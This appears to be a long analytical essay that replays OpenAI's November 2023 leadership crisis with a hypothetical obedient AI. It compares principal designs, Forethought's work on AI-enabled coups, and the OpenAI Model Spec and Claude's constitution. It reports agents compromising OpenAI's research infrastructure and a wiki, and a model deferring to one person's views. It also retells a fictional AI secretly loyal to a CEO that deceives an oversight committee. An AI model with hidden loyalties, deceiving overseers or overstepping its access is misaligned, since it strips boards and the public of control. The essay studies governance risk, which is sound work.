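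Equity also changes how much risk employees want. Employees paid only a salary usually prefer a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails, and mostly other people get rich if it succeeds. Those with a large equity stake share in the gains, and a skilled AI developer could find another job quickly if the gamble failed. During the crisis, investors considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, but the company's share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had been arranging that sale himself, as Skeet (2023) noted a few days after his return.

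Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified in court for the company that it was deeply committed to safety and dedicated to its mission. On cross-examination he confirmed that his equity had been worth more than $10 million, Local News Matters reported. At a staff meeting in 2018, Achiam had told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and his colleagues gave him a trophy with a small golden donkey on it. His stake does not prove that he stopped caring about safety, but it makes it harder for others, and perhaps for Achiam himself, to tell whether concern for safety or money was behind his support for Altman.

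If OpenAI's staff were enforcing its mission, they should have been willing to do so when it cost them money. Hwang and Lund compare OpenAI with Amazon, which refused when more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking it to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. They take the contrast as a sign that nonprofits leave more room for employees to enforce a purpose. But Amazon's employees were a tiny part of its workforce, and they were asking the company to give up revenue. OpenAI's employees asked for something that their largest investor also wanted and that would protect the value of their own shares. The comparison shows that nearly all of a company's staff can win with an investor's help, but it does not quite show that they can enforce its mission.

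A better test would compare the signing rates of employees with large and small stakes. No such figures are public, and they might not help much, because nearly everyone signed.

When OpenAI later dissolved the team on which Rosie Campbell studied the risks of AGI, its members could look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. She testified that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work, according to The Mendocino Voice. The staff had been able to bring back a chief executive in five days, but they did not save her team, most likely because dissolving it did not threaten anyone else's shares or job. This is only one example, but it suggests that employees are a much weaker check when the mission matters mainly to a few of them than when almost all of them have the same interest.

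The law did not give them this role either. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive it finds is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. John Coates, a Harvard law professor whom OpenAI called to rebut him, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly wrong, but the disagreements that Local News Matters describes were about the nonprofit's financial deals.

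Typically only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit board, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. An attorney general could hardly have investigated and gone to court within five days. If the directors were making a terrible mistake, only the staff were close enough to stop them in time. Hwang and Lund concede that enforcement by employees can also do harm, and in this case nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether the staff were correcting a mistake or doing harm.

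### Ice cream and chocolate

All four explanations rest on a single crisis at an unusual company. The result might have been different if the board had made a different announcement that Friday or if Microsoft had preferred to wait, but this can't be tested. Fried and Reiter know of only two other companies that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians who could override them: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the guardians.

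When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would appoint its own members and protect the company's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, despite the board's decision.

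Fried and Reiter think unaccountable directors at both companies did damage and defeated their own purpose. The two cases also fit the distinction between formal and real authority. Unilever ran the business, so it could carry out the policy it preferred and leave the directors to sue. OpenAI's staff had real authority because they did the company's work and could refuse to continue.

OpenAI's directors had full control of the company and lost it in five days. Ben & Jerry's independent board had only limited powers, yet most of its members held on for more than four years, until a new owner changed the bylaws and pushed them out. Some of the difference is probably that an ice cream factory does not depend on a few hundred researchers who can all move to the same competitor over a weekend. This is a reasonable guess at best, because it rests on only two cases.

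Many other charities own companies without such trouble. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of those he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. One of his examples was the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company.

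Hershey's calm is weak evidence about who would win a fight between the trust and the other investors, though. The school that the trust funds has more to spend when the company sells more chocolate, so the trust and the other investors usually want the same thing. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the trust could have far less influence over Hershey than its legal rights suggest, and neither side would have much reason to test that influence.

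## The same five days with an obedient AI in the company

OpenAI's staff could decide the dispute in November 2023 because the company could not run without them. If an AI had been doing most of their work, the result would have depended much more on whose orders the AI took. The replay that follows is hypothetical.

Suppose an intent-aligned AI was already doing most of OpenAI's work that autumn. It wrote and tested code, kept the servers running, managed the company's accounts and answered customers, while about 770 people directed it and checked the results. Everything else is unchanged, including the directors, the bylaws, the contracts with Microsoft and the four votes to dismiss Altman.

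The AI in this replay is better behaved than real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Fortune (2026) reported evidence that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page. The replay leaves out such failures because the question of who is in charge arises even when an AI obeys perfectly.

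### Five possible principals

OpenAI could have built the AI to recognize its principal in at least five ways:

- By name. The AI obeys Sam Altman, whatever job he holds.
- By office. It obeys whoever is chief executive.
- By vote. It obeys a valid majority of the board.
- By credentials. It obeys anyone who signs in with a working account.
- By copy. Each copy obeys whoever runs it, which takes the model weights and enough computers.

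A real system would probably mix these. Employees at most companies already obey the chief executive, and most software obeys whoever has the password. Loyalty to a named person sounds the strangest, but the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a leading model already in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Users had no reason to expect that preference for one person, though it is far from taking the person's orders.

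### Before the vote

The AI would have mattered before the vote because the four directors needed secrecy. If it had managed OpenAI's email and calendars and had obeyed Altman, either as an individual or as chief executive, it would have had good reason to tell him about a 52-page memo arguing for his dismissal. To keep their plans secret, the directors would have had to avoid the company's systems.

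An AI could also have changed how much the directors knew. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who has a private AI adviser. The AI partly replaces the board's advice, so the chief executive has less reason to share information with directors. Firms respond by making their boards less independent, which restores information sharing but weakens supervision, so chief executives lose their jobs less often. In the model, an AI that the board uses partly offsets these effects.

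Aghion and Tirole's apartment building example illustrates how large that offset could be. If an AI raised the committee's chance of understanding the boiler from 20% to 90%, the committee would get its way 90% of the time instead of 20%, and the caretaker only 9%.

An AI with access to the safety review records could have told OpenAI's outside directors in minutes which GPT-4 enhancements had received approval. That might have cleared Altman of some accusations, or given the directors the complete case against him that they lacked on Friday.

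But an AI that obeyed only a majority of the board might not have helped the outside directors, who held just three of the six seats until Sutskever joined them. They would have had to rely on each director's right to examine the company's records, and the AI would have had to treat a request made under that right as an instruction from the board. Altman was a director too, so he could presumably have asked the same AI which records his colleagues had been reading.

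### Noon on 17 November

In the replay, closing Altman's accounts after the noon call is the AI's job.

An AI that obeys Altman by name would still treat him as its principal after learning that he had lost his job. From his hotel in Las Vegas, he could keep assigning it work and have it take down the board's announcement, so whether the dismissal took effect would largely be up to him. When the board fired him, he agreed to support Murati. If he had told the AI to do the same, it would have followed her until he changed his mind a few hours later.

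An AI that obeys the chief executive needs someone to tell it who that is, and it must already accept that the directors have the authority to fill the post. The directors signed the papers on Thursday and told Altman on Friday. If they had told the AI on Thursday, Altman would still have been its principal until the change took effect the next day. It would have tried to tell him, because he would certainly have wanted to know. The directors could safely inform this AI only at the moment Murati took over.

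An AI that obeys a valid majority has to judge what makes a majority valid. Whether it obeyed the other four directors could have depended on which of their decisions reached it first. Altman and Brockman had no notice of a meeting and would not have consented in writing, so under the 2016 bylaws the AI should have rejected Altman's dismissal if it arrived before the removal of both men from the board. If their removal had arrived first, the four remaining directors could have dismissed Altman by unanimous consent.

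Even this AI would depend on a person for the facts. Someone would have to give it the current bylaws and vouch that the signatures were real. An employee who supported Altman could have caused a good deal of trouble just by doing either of these slowly.

Under the credentials design, the board's vote to fire Altman has no direct effect, and he remains a principal until someone closes his account. The outside directors would have needed Sutskever or a willing administrator to close it. After that, the AI's principals would be the several hundred employees who still had working accounts, and they could give it contradictory orders.

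An AI that obeys whoever runs it would have followed OpenAI's engineers that Friday, and at noon they had not yet taken a side.

### The night of 19 November

By Sunday evening, three people had some claim to run OpenAI. Murati was the interim chief executive, she had told Altman that she had rehired him, and the board was about to appoint Shear.

The rehiring had little legal force, but that might not have mattered if the company's AI obeyed the chief executive. Murati held that post that evening, and she could have told the AI to treat Altman's instructions as her own. He would then have regained practical control of the company while the directors were still interviewing his replacement.

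Murati might also have delayed her own removal. If the AI kept the company's record of who held each post, she could have told it to keep her listed as chief executive. The office design therefore works only if someone the chief executive does not control can update that record. In November 2023, that person would most likely have been an employee, and nearly all the employees wanted Altman back.

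An AI that obeyed the board would have ignored the rehiring and accepted Shear. Most of the company's work would have continued under him that night, no matter how few employees came to his first staff meeting.

Under the credentials design, Shear could not have used the AI, even as chief executive, until somebody made him an account. Any employee with the right permissions could have reopened Altman's account instead.

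The copy design gives the oddest result, because Nadella announced that night that Altman was joining Microsoft. If Microsoft held weights it could freely use, which is unclear from the public record, it could have started its own copy of the AI and put Altman in charge of it by Monday morning.

If Shear had found even a few people to run OpenAI's copy, two obedient systems would have had opposed orders. Shear would have told one to keep OpenAI's customers and finish its next model. Altman would have told the other to rebuild the laboratory at Microsoft and take over the same work. The two copies could start with identical weights and each do its best for its own principal, so making them more obedient would only make them compete harder.

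### The letter and the settlement

If an obedient AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work, the employees' threat to leave would have been weaker, though how much weaker would depend on the AI's design.

The vote count matters most for an AI that obeys the board. After the removal of Altman and Brockman, four directors remained, so when Sutskever signed the letter, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him three to one. The AI would have kept working for those three. It might have warned them that they were about to lose nearly all their staff, and should have if it wanted to serve them well, but their decision would have stood.

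The three directors had no vote to spare, because a majority of four is three. If one of them had changed sides, the board would have split two to two and could have decided nothing new, leaving Shear in office under the last valid vote. Altman needed Sutskever and two of the three to reverse the dismissal, so in the replay his supporters would have done better to lobby two directors than to collect 747 signatures.

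Sutskever's change of sides would also have slowed the board down. The other three could no longer appoint or dismiss an officer by unanimous written consent, so under the 2016 text they would have needed a meeting and 48 hours' notice. Or they could have first removed him from the board, which took only three of the four signatures, and then acted unanimously.

The table follows each design through the five days. It assumes that the human staff are still there and behave as they did.

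| The AI obeys | Noon, 17 November | Night of 19 November | Staff letter | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman by name** | Ignores the dismissal unless Altman accepts it | Ignores Shear | Altman hardly needs it | Altman can refuse terms unless a court forces him |
| **The chief executive** | Follows Altman until someone tells it about Murati | Follows Murati, who can let Altman give orders; follows Shear once someone records his appointment | Keeps working for Shear | Follows Altman after the board reappoints him and someone tells it |
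| **A valid majority of the board** | Carries out the dismissal if the paperwork is in order | Ignores Altman's rehiring and accepts Shear | Keeps working for three directors against one | Directors can hold out for much better terms |
| **Anyone with credentials** | Follows Altman until someone closes his account | Staff can readmit Altman and keep Shear out | The signers already control the AI | Staff can largely dictate terms |
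| **Whoever runs the copy** | Follows OpenAI's engineers | Microsoft's copy may work for Altman while OpenAI's works for Shear | Staff who leave can use Microsoft's copy | Microsoft and Altman need the board much less |

An AI designed to stop and wait when the people above it disagree would not be neutral either. If the AI had stopped all work on Friday, ChatGPT would probably have failed soon after, and the directors would have faced angry customers even earlier than they did. If it had kept the service running but refused to change anyone's access, the result would have depended on when the freeze began. Altman would have kept his accounts if it began before noon on Friday and lost them if it began that afternoon.

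Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, makes a similar point about armies. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, he says that someone attempting a coup might need only 10% of a country's military AI to be secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### An AI that cannot resign

If an intent-aligned AI had been doing all the work of OpenAI's human staff, there would have been no employees to sign the letter. The AI would have had no career to pursue elsewhere and no unvested equity for Microsoft to match. It could have objected to an order, but it would not have refused.

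The staff also had to guess what their colleagues would do. Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's theory, from *Seizing Power*, that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince everyone they have already won. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where Campbell and Sutskever signed partly because of what they expected their colleagues to do. Copies of an obedient AI would have no such reason to care who was winning, and would follow whoever's authority they recognized, even if that person had no other supporters.

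If the AI had recognized the board's authority, the dismissal would have lasted. A 15-minute video call would have been enough to replace the chief executive, and the directors would not have needed Murati to calm anyone. They could have kept their reasons to themselves indefinitely. They could also have closed the company if they thought its mission required that, although Microsoft would still have had grounds to object because it held a veto over mergers and dissolution.

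The directors had relied partly on second-hand stories about Altman and had not heard his side. A board that makes a bad decision has to face human staff who know the business and can refuse to go along. With this AI, the directors' own judgment would have been almost the only protection against their mistakes. People who think the directors were right about Altman may still find the AI's obedience attractive.

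If the AI recognized Altman's authority, the board could not have removed him in practice. All the directors could have voted against him, and the company would still have been following his orders the next morning. His assurance in June 2023 that the board could fire him would have remained formally true. The directors would probably also have had less evidence, with no Murati to take screenshots and no safety researcher to complain.

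An AI that obeyed the office of chief executive could end up on either side, depending on who updated the record of who held the office. With the staff gone, the AI itself might update it, on the orders of the person already listed there. Under the credentials design, the result would depend on who still had an account after the last employee left, most likely the chief executive.

The two sides compromised because each could hurt the other. If an AI that obeyed only one side had replaced the staff, that side would have had much less reason to concede anything.

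No company has reached this point. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every workday of human labor, by its own count, though an agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents' output included very little high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to release a model.

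According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), by November 2026 agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of one kind of complex coding task. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. TechRadar reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, have said that automating everything is not the goal. So a mass resignation would still do OpenAI serious harm. But employees have power over the company because they are hard to replace, and that power could shrink considerably without anyone deciding to take it away.

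### Forethought's argument about loyal AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the same argument about whole countries. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who will refuse some orders. Davidson's example in the interview is Ghana, where the leaders of a military coup eventually handed power back because too much of society would not cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI loyal to a single leader could replace those soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought also warns of AI with hidden loyalties, and of a few people having the most powerful AI to themselves. It thinks all three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

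Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms as well as leaders' orders, and it does not assume that AI will obey leaders by default. But leaders have an interest in loyal AI and the authority to push for it, and in a crisis fewer people check what leaders are doing. Writing down what an AI should do instead is also hard, because leaders often have a right to give orders.

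In one of Forethought's illustrations, an AI company is building an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want the AI to refuse unethical orders, but management argues that this would harm productivity, so the company trains it to follow any legal instruction. Nobody in the story is plotting anything, but the same AI would help an executive who later began to plot.

Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power. The OpenAI staff showed how strong such a check can be, but they used it against a probably lawful decision by the body responsible for supervising the chief executive. The ability to refuse restrains anyone who gives orders, including people entitled to give them. Without it, bad orders would be easier to carry out, and so would good but unpopular ones.

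Forethought therefore wants rules in place before AI becomes that capable. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around an AI company's security or plant hidden loyalties in later models. Companies should log and review how their own people use AI, and their security should hold even against senior executives. An appendix adds that AI in private companies should not help executives do anything that would undermine the board's or shareholders' ability to oversee them, a rule that closely fits OpenAI's dispute.

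Under that rule, an AI would have refused to help Altman mislead the directors about a safety review, if he had asked. It would also have refused to help Murati bring him back without the board's knowledge. It could reasonably have either helped write the staff letter or refused, because most signers were not executives, but Murati was an executive and signed it, and the letter demanded that the entire board resign.

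Forethought also suggests that AI should, if possible, follow only orders that match the official purpose of the institution it works for. At OpenAI, Kwon and Toner disagreed about whether that purpose allowed the board to let the company collapse. An AI with this rule would have had to decide which of them understood the charter better.

Forethought considers three ways an AI could handle unclear cases and sees a danger in each. The AI could follow what the people who wrote its rules intended, but that would give those people too much power. It could predict how an appointed committee would rule, but the committee could then take control by issuing outrageous rulings. Or it could interpret the text on its own, but it might then act on a loophole nobody had foreseen.

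Removing Altman from the board first, to avoid giving him notice of his dismissal, might equally look like such a loophole or an ordinary use of the bylaws. An AI that paused over this question on Friday at noon would have given Altman time to organize. Forethought most firmly advises testing AI systems and their rules in advance on as many strange cases as possible, and this would be a good one to include.

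Forethought also recommends strong, independent boards and a continuing say for employees after AI can replace them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board and employees opposed each other, and Forethought does not say which should prevail in such a case. This may not trouble Forethought much, because it aims to keep any one group from being able to act alone. It thanks Helen Toner, among many others, for comments on the work.

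### A committee that only seems to be in charge

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* draws on Forethought's work to tell a fictional story set mostly in 2027 and 2028. By then AI does most of the research at OpenBrain, an invented company with a clear lead over its rivals. Its chief executive expects the government to push him aside. He uses an unmonitored AI to make the company's next models secretly loyal to him, though they appear to follow the company's rules.

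The government steps in, but too late. The President creates an oversight committee that makes OpenBrain's decisions by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. When some members consider taking more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it. The members believe they share control of the AI, but it works for the chief executive, who eventually becomes the real power behind a new president.

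The committee is in a worse position than OpenAI's board was. OpenAI's directors found out within hours that the executives would not follow them, which gave them a chance to bargain. An AI secretly loyal to Altman could have closed his accounts as ordered, reported that all was well and kept serving him. It might have prevented the vote by advising the outside directors in October that Sutskever's evidence was too weak.

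Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not take over by itself. These are personal guesses. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 50% chance would halve them, to between 1% and 10%. The team thinks the probability is higher if it includes small groups as well as individuals.

The story also depends on several assumptions. Developers must be able to give AI the goals they intend, yet nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. One company must be well ahead of the others, and its chief executive must want power badly enough to take it. The authors admit that the first two assumptions fit together uneasily, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals will struggle to know whether it has the right ones. The chief executive in the story has the same problem, because he couldn't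 tell an AI that was loyal to him from one that was only using him until it was too late.

Davidson gives reasons to think a company would find this harder than a head of state would. A president can openly demand loyal AI and claim a legitimate reason for it, but a company that wants to control AI throughout society has to keep the loyalty hidden. Employees might test for it, and someone could discover it years later by examining a stored copy of the weights.

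These obstacles matter less to a chief executive who only wants to keep his job. An AI company could openly tell its internal AI to follow the chief executive, as most staff already do, and the directors might approve that as ordinary management. Forethought thinks it may be easy for the head of a private company to demand such loyalty. The directors might not notice that they had weakened their power to dismiss him until they tried to use it.

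OpenAI's founders had worried about something similar. The AI Futures Project quotes an old email in which Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". In it, he also argued against any structure that would let the recipient become a dictator. Giving a nonprofit board power over the chief executive was one way to prevent that, but it depended on people carrying out the board's decisions.

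The AI Futures Project believes that a government that was concerned enough could stop chief executives from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own. But before AI could hide its goals, the government would need to know what AI companies were doing and have tamper-proof oversight of everyone who worked there.

### Whether outsiders could act within days

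The replay may exaggerate the winner's power because it leaves out the outside constraints on OpenAI. Whoever the AI obeyed, OpenAI would still have been a Delaware corporation, subject to regulators and running on another company's computers.

Courts could have done more than the replay has allowed so far. Delaware's Court of Chancery can expedite disputes over who validly holds a corporate office, and it can order both sides to leave things as they are until it rules. If Altman had kept control through an AI that obeyed him personally, a judge could have ordered him to give up that control and punished him for contempt if he refused, without having to persuade the AI. The AI would have resisted the board only as long as Altman did, because once he gave in, it would have followed his instruction to obey it.

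A court can issue a temporary order within days, but it usually takes weeks or months to decide who is right. An order to leave things as they are would favor whoever the AI was obeying when the order arrived. The judge would need some way to check that Altman had really given up control, but the replay has removed the staff, who would be best able to check.

Regulators are slower. The Competition and Markets Authority reached its conclusion about Microsoft's influence more than 15 months after the crisis. It was not treating the matter as an emergency. An urgent case would have been quicker, but it could hardly have been finished in five days.

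Governments can act faster when they want to. In 2026 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to remove Claude's safeguards on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and labeled the company a supply chain risk when it refused. *The Anthropic Dilemma*, a self-published essay, says that a federal judge found the government's actions to be illegal retaliation, and that the military was still using Claude in active operations in May. If that account is right, the government's speed did not ensure that it acted lawfully, and it had trouble giving up an AI it depended on.

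How much a delay matters depends on how much an AI can do in the meantime. Forethought suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might do a month's or even a year's thinking in one day. At that rate, each copy would have done between five months' and five years' thinking for the winner over the five days. The AI of 2026 is much less capable, so for now a court order that arrives within a week would still come in time to prevent most of the damage.

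Computing suppliers can act fastest. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its own training system, then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Whoever controls the machines can do this without persuading the AI or its principal. Partial limits are less effective. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power that class of models used for the affected kind of training fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. A supplier that wanted to stop a rebellious chief executive would probably have to cut off all the company's computing power.

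In November 2023 OpenAI's computing supplier was Microsoft, which wanted Altman back. Microsoft would have had little reason to switch off an AI that obeyed him, so the board would have lacked the quickest outside check on it. An AI that obeyed the board would have been much more vulnerable, because it would have run entirely on Microsoft's machines. Switching it off would have disrupted Microsoft's own products and probably broken its contract with OpenAI. But with no OpenAI staff left to hire, threatening a shutdown would have been Microsoft's most obvious way to pressure the directors.

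## What developers' written rules say about who is in charge

Microsoft could have switched off OpenAI's hypothetical AI without knowing whose orders it took, but the directors, Altman and the staff would have needed to know. OpenAI had not yet published anything that told them. It released the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in 2024. Anthropic had published a "constitution" for Claude in May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply it to new situations, so Anthropic wrote another.

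Developers around the world have begun to publish written rules for their AI models, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI, which wrote its Spec mainly for people, released the current version on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The previous revision came ten weeks earlier, on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic published its new constitution on 21 January 2026. It runs to 84 pages and its primary audience is Claude itself, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

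### Who ranks above whom

Under the Spec, every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From highest to lowest, OpenAI (2025) listed the levels as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Spec and the detailed policies it contains. Only OpenAI can give system-level instructions. Developers are the customers who build products on the models. Guidelines are defaults that even hints from context can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with an older version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

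The highest authority is therefore a written document. Neither a chief executive nor a director could override a root rule by typing an order to the model. They would have to get the document changed and the model retrained.

Staff are mostly responsible for changing the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose an edit and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. The contributing functions it names are departments such as research, safety, policy and legal, so board directors are included, if at all, under "other functions". If OpenAI had used this procedure in November 2023, nearly everyone taking part would have signed the letter against the board.

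Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude, and then users. The ranking is not strict, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. If these parties disagree about safety, including how people should oversee and correct Claude, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not that it is especially wise. It adds that an AI choosing its own overseer would be dangerous in itself.

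Anthropic can also give Claude more detailed guidelines, on medical advice for example, but says these should never conflict with the constitution. At both companies, then, an official who wants the model to do something unusual is constrained by a document as well as by colleagues.

Neither document describes a purely intent-aligned AI. OpenAI's root rules forbid some actions no matter who asks, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even Anthropic if the request is seriously unethical. OpenAI's version is closer to plain obedience. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the person has overlooked, but the person decides. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI.

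In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own aim, and that its models should not pursue it independently. That principle would have kept a model out of the argument between Toner and Kwon about whether the company's collapse could serve its mission. A model trained on it should not side with the directors on the grounds that their duty was to humanity, or with the executives on the grounds that humanity needs OpenAI.

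### Someone who claims to speak for the company

Under the Spec, an instruction's authority depends on the label of the message that contains it, such as "system", "developer" or "user". The software around the model sets that label, so a user who writes "I am the chief executive of OpenAI" still has only a user's authority. The model should also not let a user's message influence how it interprets higher-level rules, so a persuasive argument about who really runs the company should make no difference.

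The same principle creates a difficulty for a board, because quoted text, files and web search results have no authority by default. An AI agent that found the directors' signed resolution in an email attachment, or read the dismissal notice on OpenAI's website, could have learned that Altman had been dismissed, but neither document would have counted as an instruction. Someone would still have had to put the board's decision into a message with a label that carried authority.

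Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which normally stays out of conversations. Claude treats people as operators or users according to their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic executive who opens an ordinary chat is a user. Claude can be less wary of an unverified message that claims higher authority if the message asks it to be more cautious. In a leadership dispute, an impostor would therefore find it easier to get Claude to stop doing something than to start.

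### Insiders and illegitimate power

Under Anthropic's written rules, if someone steals Claude's weights, or a person or group inside the company tries to bypass its official processes for deciding how to train, oversee, deploy and correct Claude, the people giving the orders are not legitimate principals. Given strong evidence of this, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes.

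Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining and shutdown. Anthropic does not want Claude to use its opinion of its principals to justify such behavior. This is a sensible precaution, since a model could be wrong about who is legitimate, but it means Claude can oppose a usurper only by refusing to help.

The constitution also absolutely bans Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. In lesser cases, Claude should still refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning resembles Forethought's argument that loyal AI could replace the people a coup needs.

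The absolute ban is far too narrow to cover a fight over one company's chief executive. The broader principle might cover it, but would not clearly favor either side. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people gain power through a process widely recognized as fair, remain subject to meaningful checks, and act openly. The directors' vote was probably valid, but they acted in secret and nobody could vote them out. The staff published their demands and threatened only to resign, which they were free to do, but they wanted to remove the one body that could dismiss Altman.

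OpenAI's closest equivalent is one of the Spec's "red lines", commitments that cover all uses of its models. Under this one, humanity should keep control over how AI is used and how developers shape its behavior. OpenAI also promises not to let its models undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. According to Mowshowitz, the October update left these commitments unchanged. They protect people in general from AI and from those who misuse it, but they are little help in choosing between two groups of people at OpenAI who both claim to act for humanity.

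The October Spec's new section on oversight comes closer to addressing the problem. It says the model should support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should flag any evidence that someone has compromised that oversight. But a model could apply this rule in good faith either by telling the executives about the board's secret vote or by telling the board about the executives' defiance.

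### A dismissed chief executive on Saturday morning

Suppose nobody had closed Altman's account, and on 18 November he had told OpenAI's AI to restore Brockman's access and write to customers on the company's behalf.

Under the Spec, his authority over the model depends on which kind of message he can send, not on his job title. If he writes from an ordinary account, he is a user, and the model should do what he asks unless a higher instruction forbids it. If he can still write system messages, the model should treat his words as OpenAI's. In practice, the Spec therefore works much like the credentials design in the replay.

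Murati could have given the model a system-level instruction to take no orders from Altman. If he had only a user's account, the Spec would then clearly require the model to follow her instruction. The October version also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so it could not hand Altman's request to another agent that had never received Murati's instruction.

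But if both Altman and Murati could write system messages, the model would follow whoever had typed last, because under the Spec a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. This rule is reasonable for one person who changes their mind mid-conversation, but it works badly for two people who each believe they run the company.

The law might settle whom the model should obey, because root rules bar the model from helping anyone break it. Someone who keeps using a company's systems after losing their job may well be breaking the law. To refuse Altman on that ground, the model would have to know that the board had dismissed him, that the dismissal was valid, and that his access had ended with his job even though his password still worked. The notice on OpenAI's website would establish only that the board had dismissed him.

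If OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's constitution with its own name in place of Anthropic's, whether Claude should help Altman after his dismissal would depend on what he asked for. If he wanted help with a personal statement, Claude could treat him like any other user. If he told it to write a letter to customers presenting him as chief executive, it would probably have to refuse once it knew of the dismissal, because the letter would deceive them.

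The passage on insiders would apply if Altman tried, for example, to retrain the model or change who could supervise it. Claude would need strong evidence that he was bypassing the official processes. On Saturday morning, the dismissal notice would have been fairly good evidence of that. By Sunday evening, the interim chief executive was telling Altman that she had rehired him, and a model that had seen her message could easily have concluded that he was back.

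### A board order that the executives refuse

The reverse case is harder. Suppose the directors order OpenAI to stop training its next model, and the executives neither carry out the order nor pass it on.

Under the Spec, the training continues, because the directors' order has not reached the model as an instruction and the executives' instructions are still in force. An agent that finds the order in someone's email should perhaps flag the disagreement, since oversight may have broken down. But it would most likely report to whoever assigned its work, who answers to the executives refusing the order.

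The result changes if the directors persuade one engineer to stop the machines. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under the Model Spec's new section, the model must remain correctable and must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI's rule is clearest here, and it favors whoever is able to shut the model down. That would have suited the 2023 board if it had wanted to close the company, but the board needed the company to keep working under a new chief executive.

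Anthropic's constitution gives the directors a better argument. A board normally has authority over the executives, and a decision to stop training concerns the model itself, so executives who ignore the board's decision seem to be bypassing the official process. But that passage does not list the bodies that make up Anthropic's official processes. The executives could reply that the official process for training decisions is the one the company uses every day, which they run and in which the board has never taken part.

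Claude would need to read the bylaws, find out whether the board had delegated such decisions, and check that the directors had voted properly. If the evidence favored the board, Claude should stop helping the executives, and the training would slow down or stop, as the board wanted.

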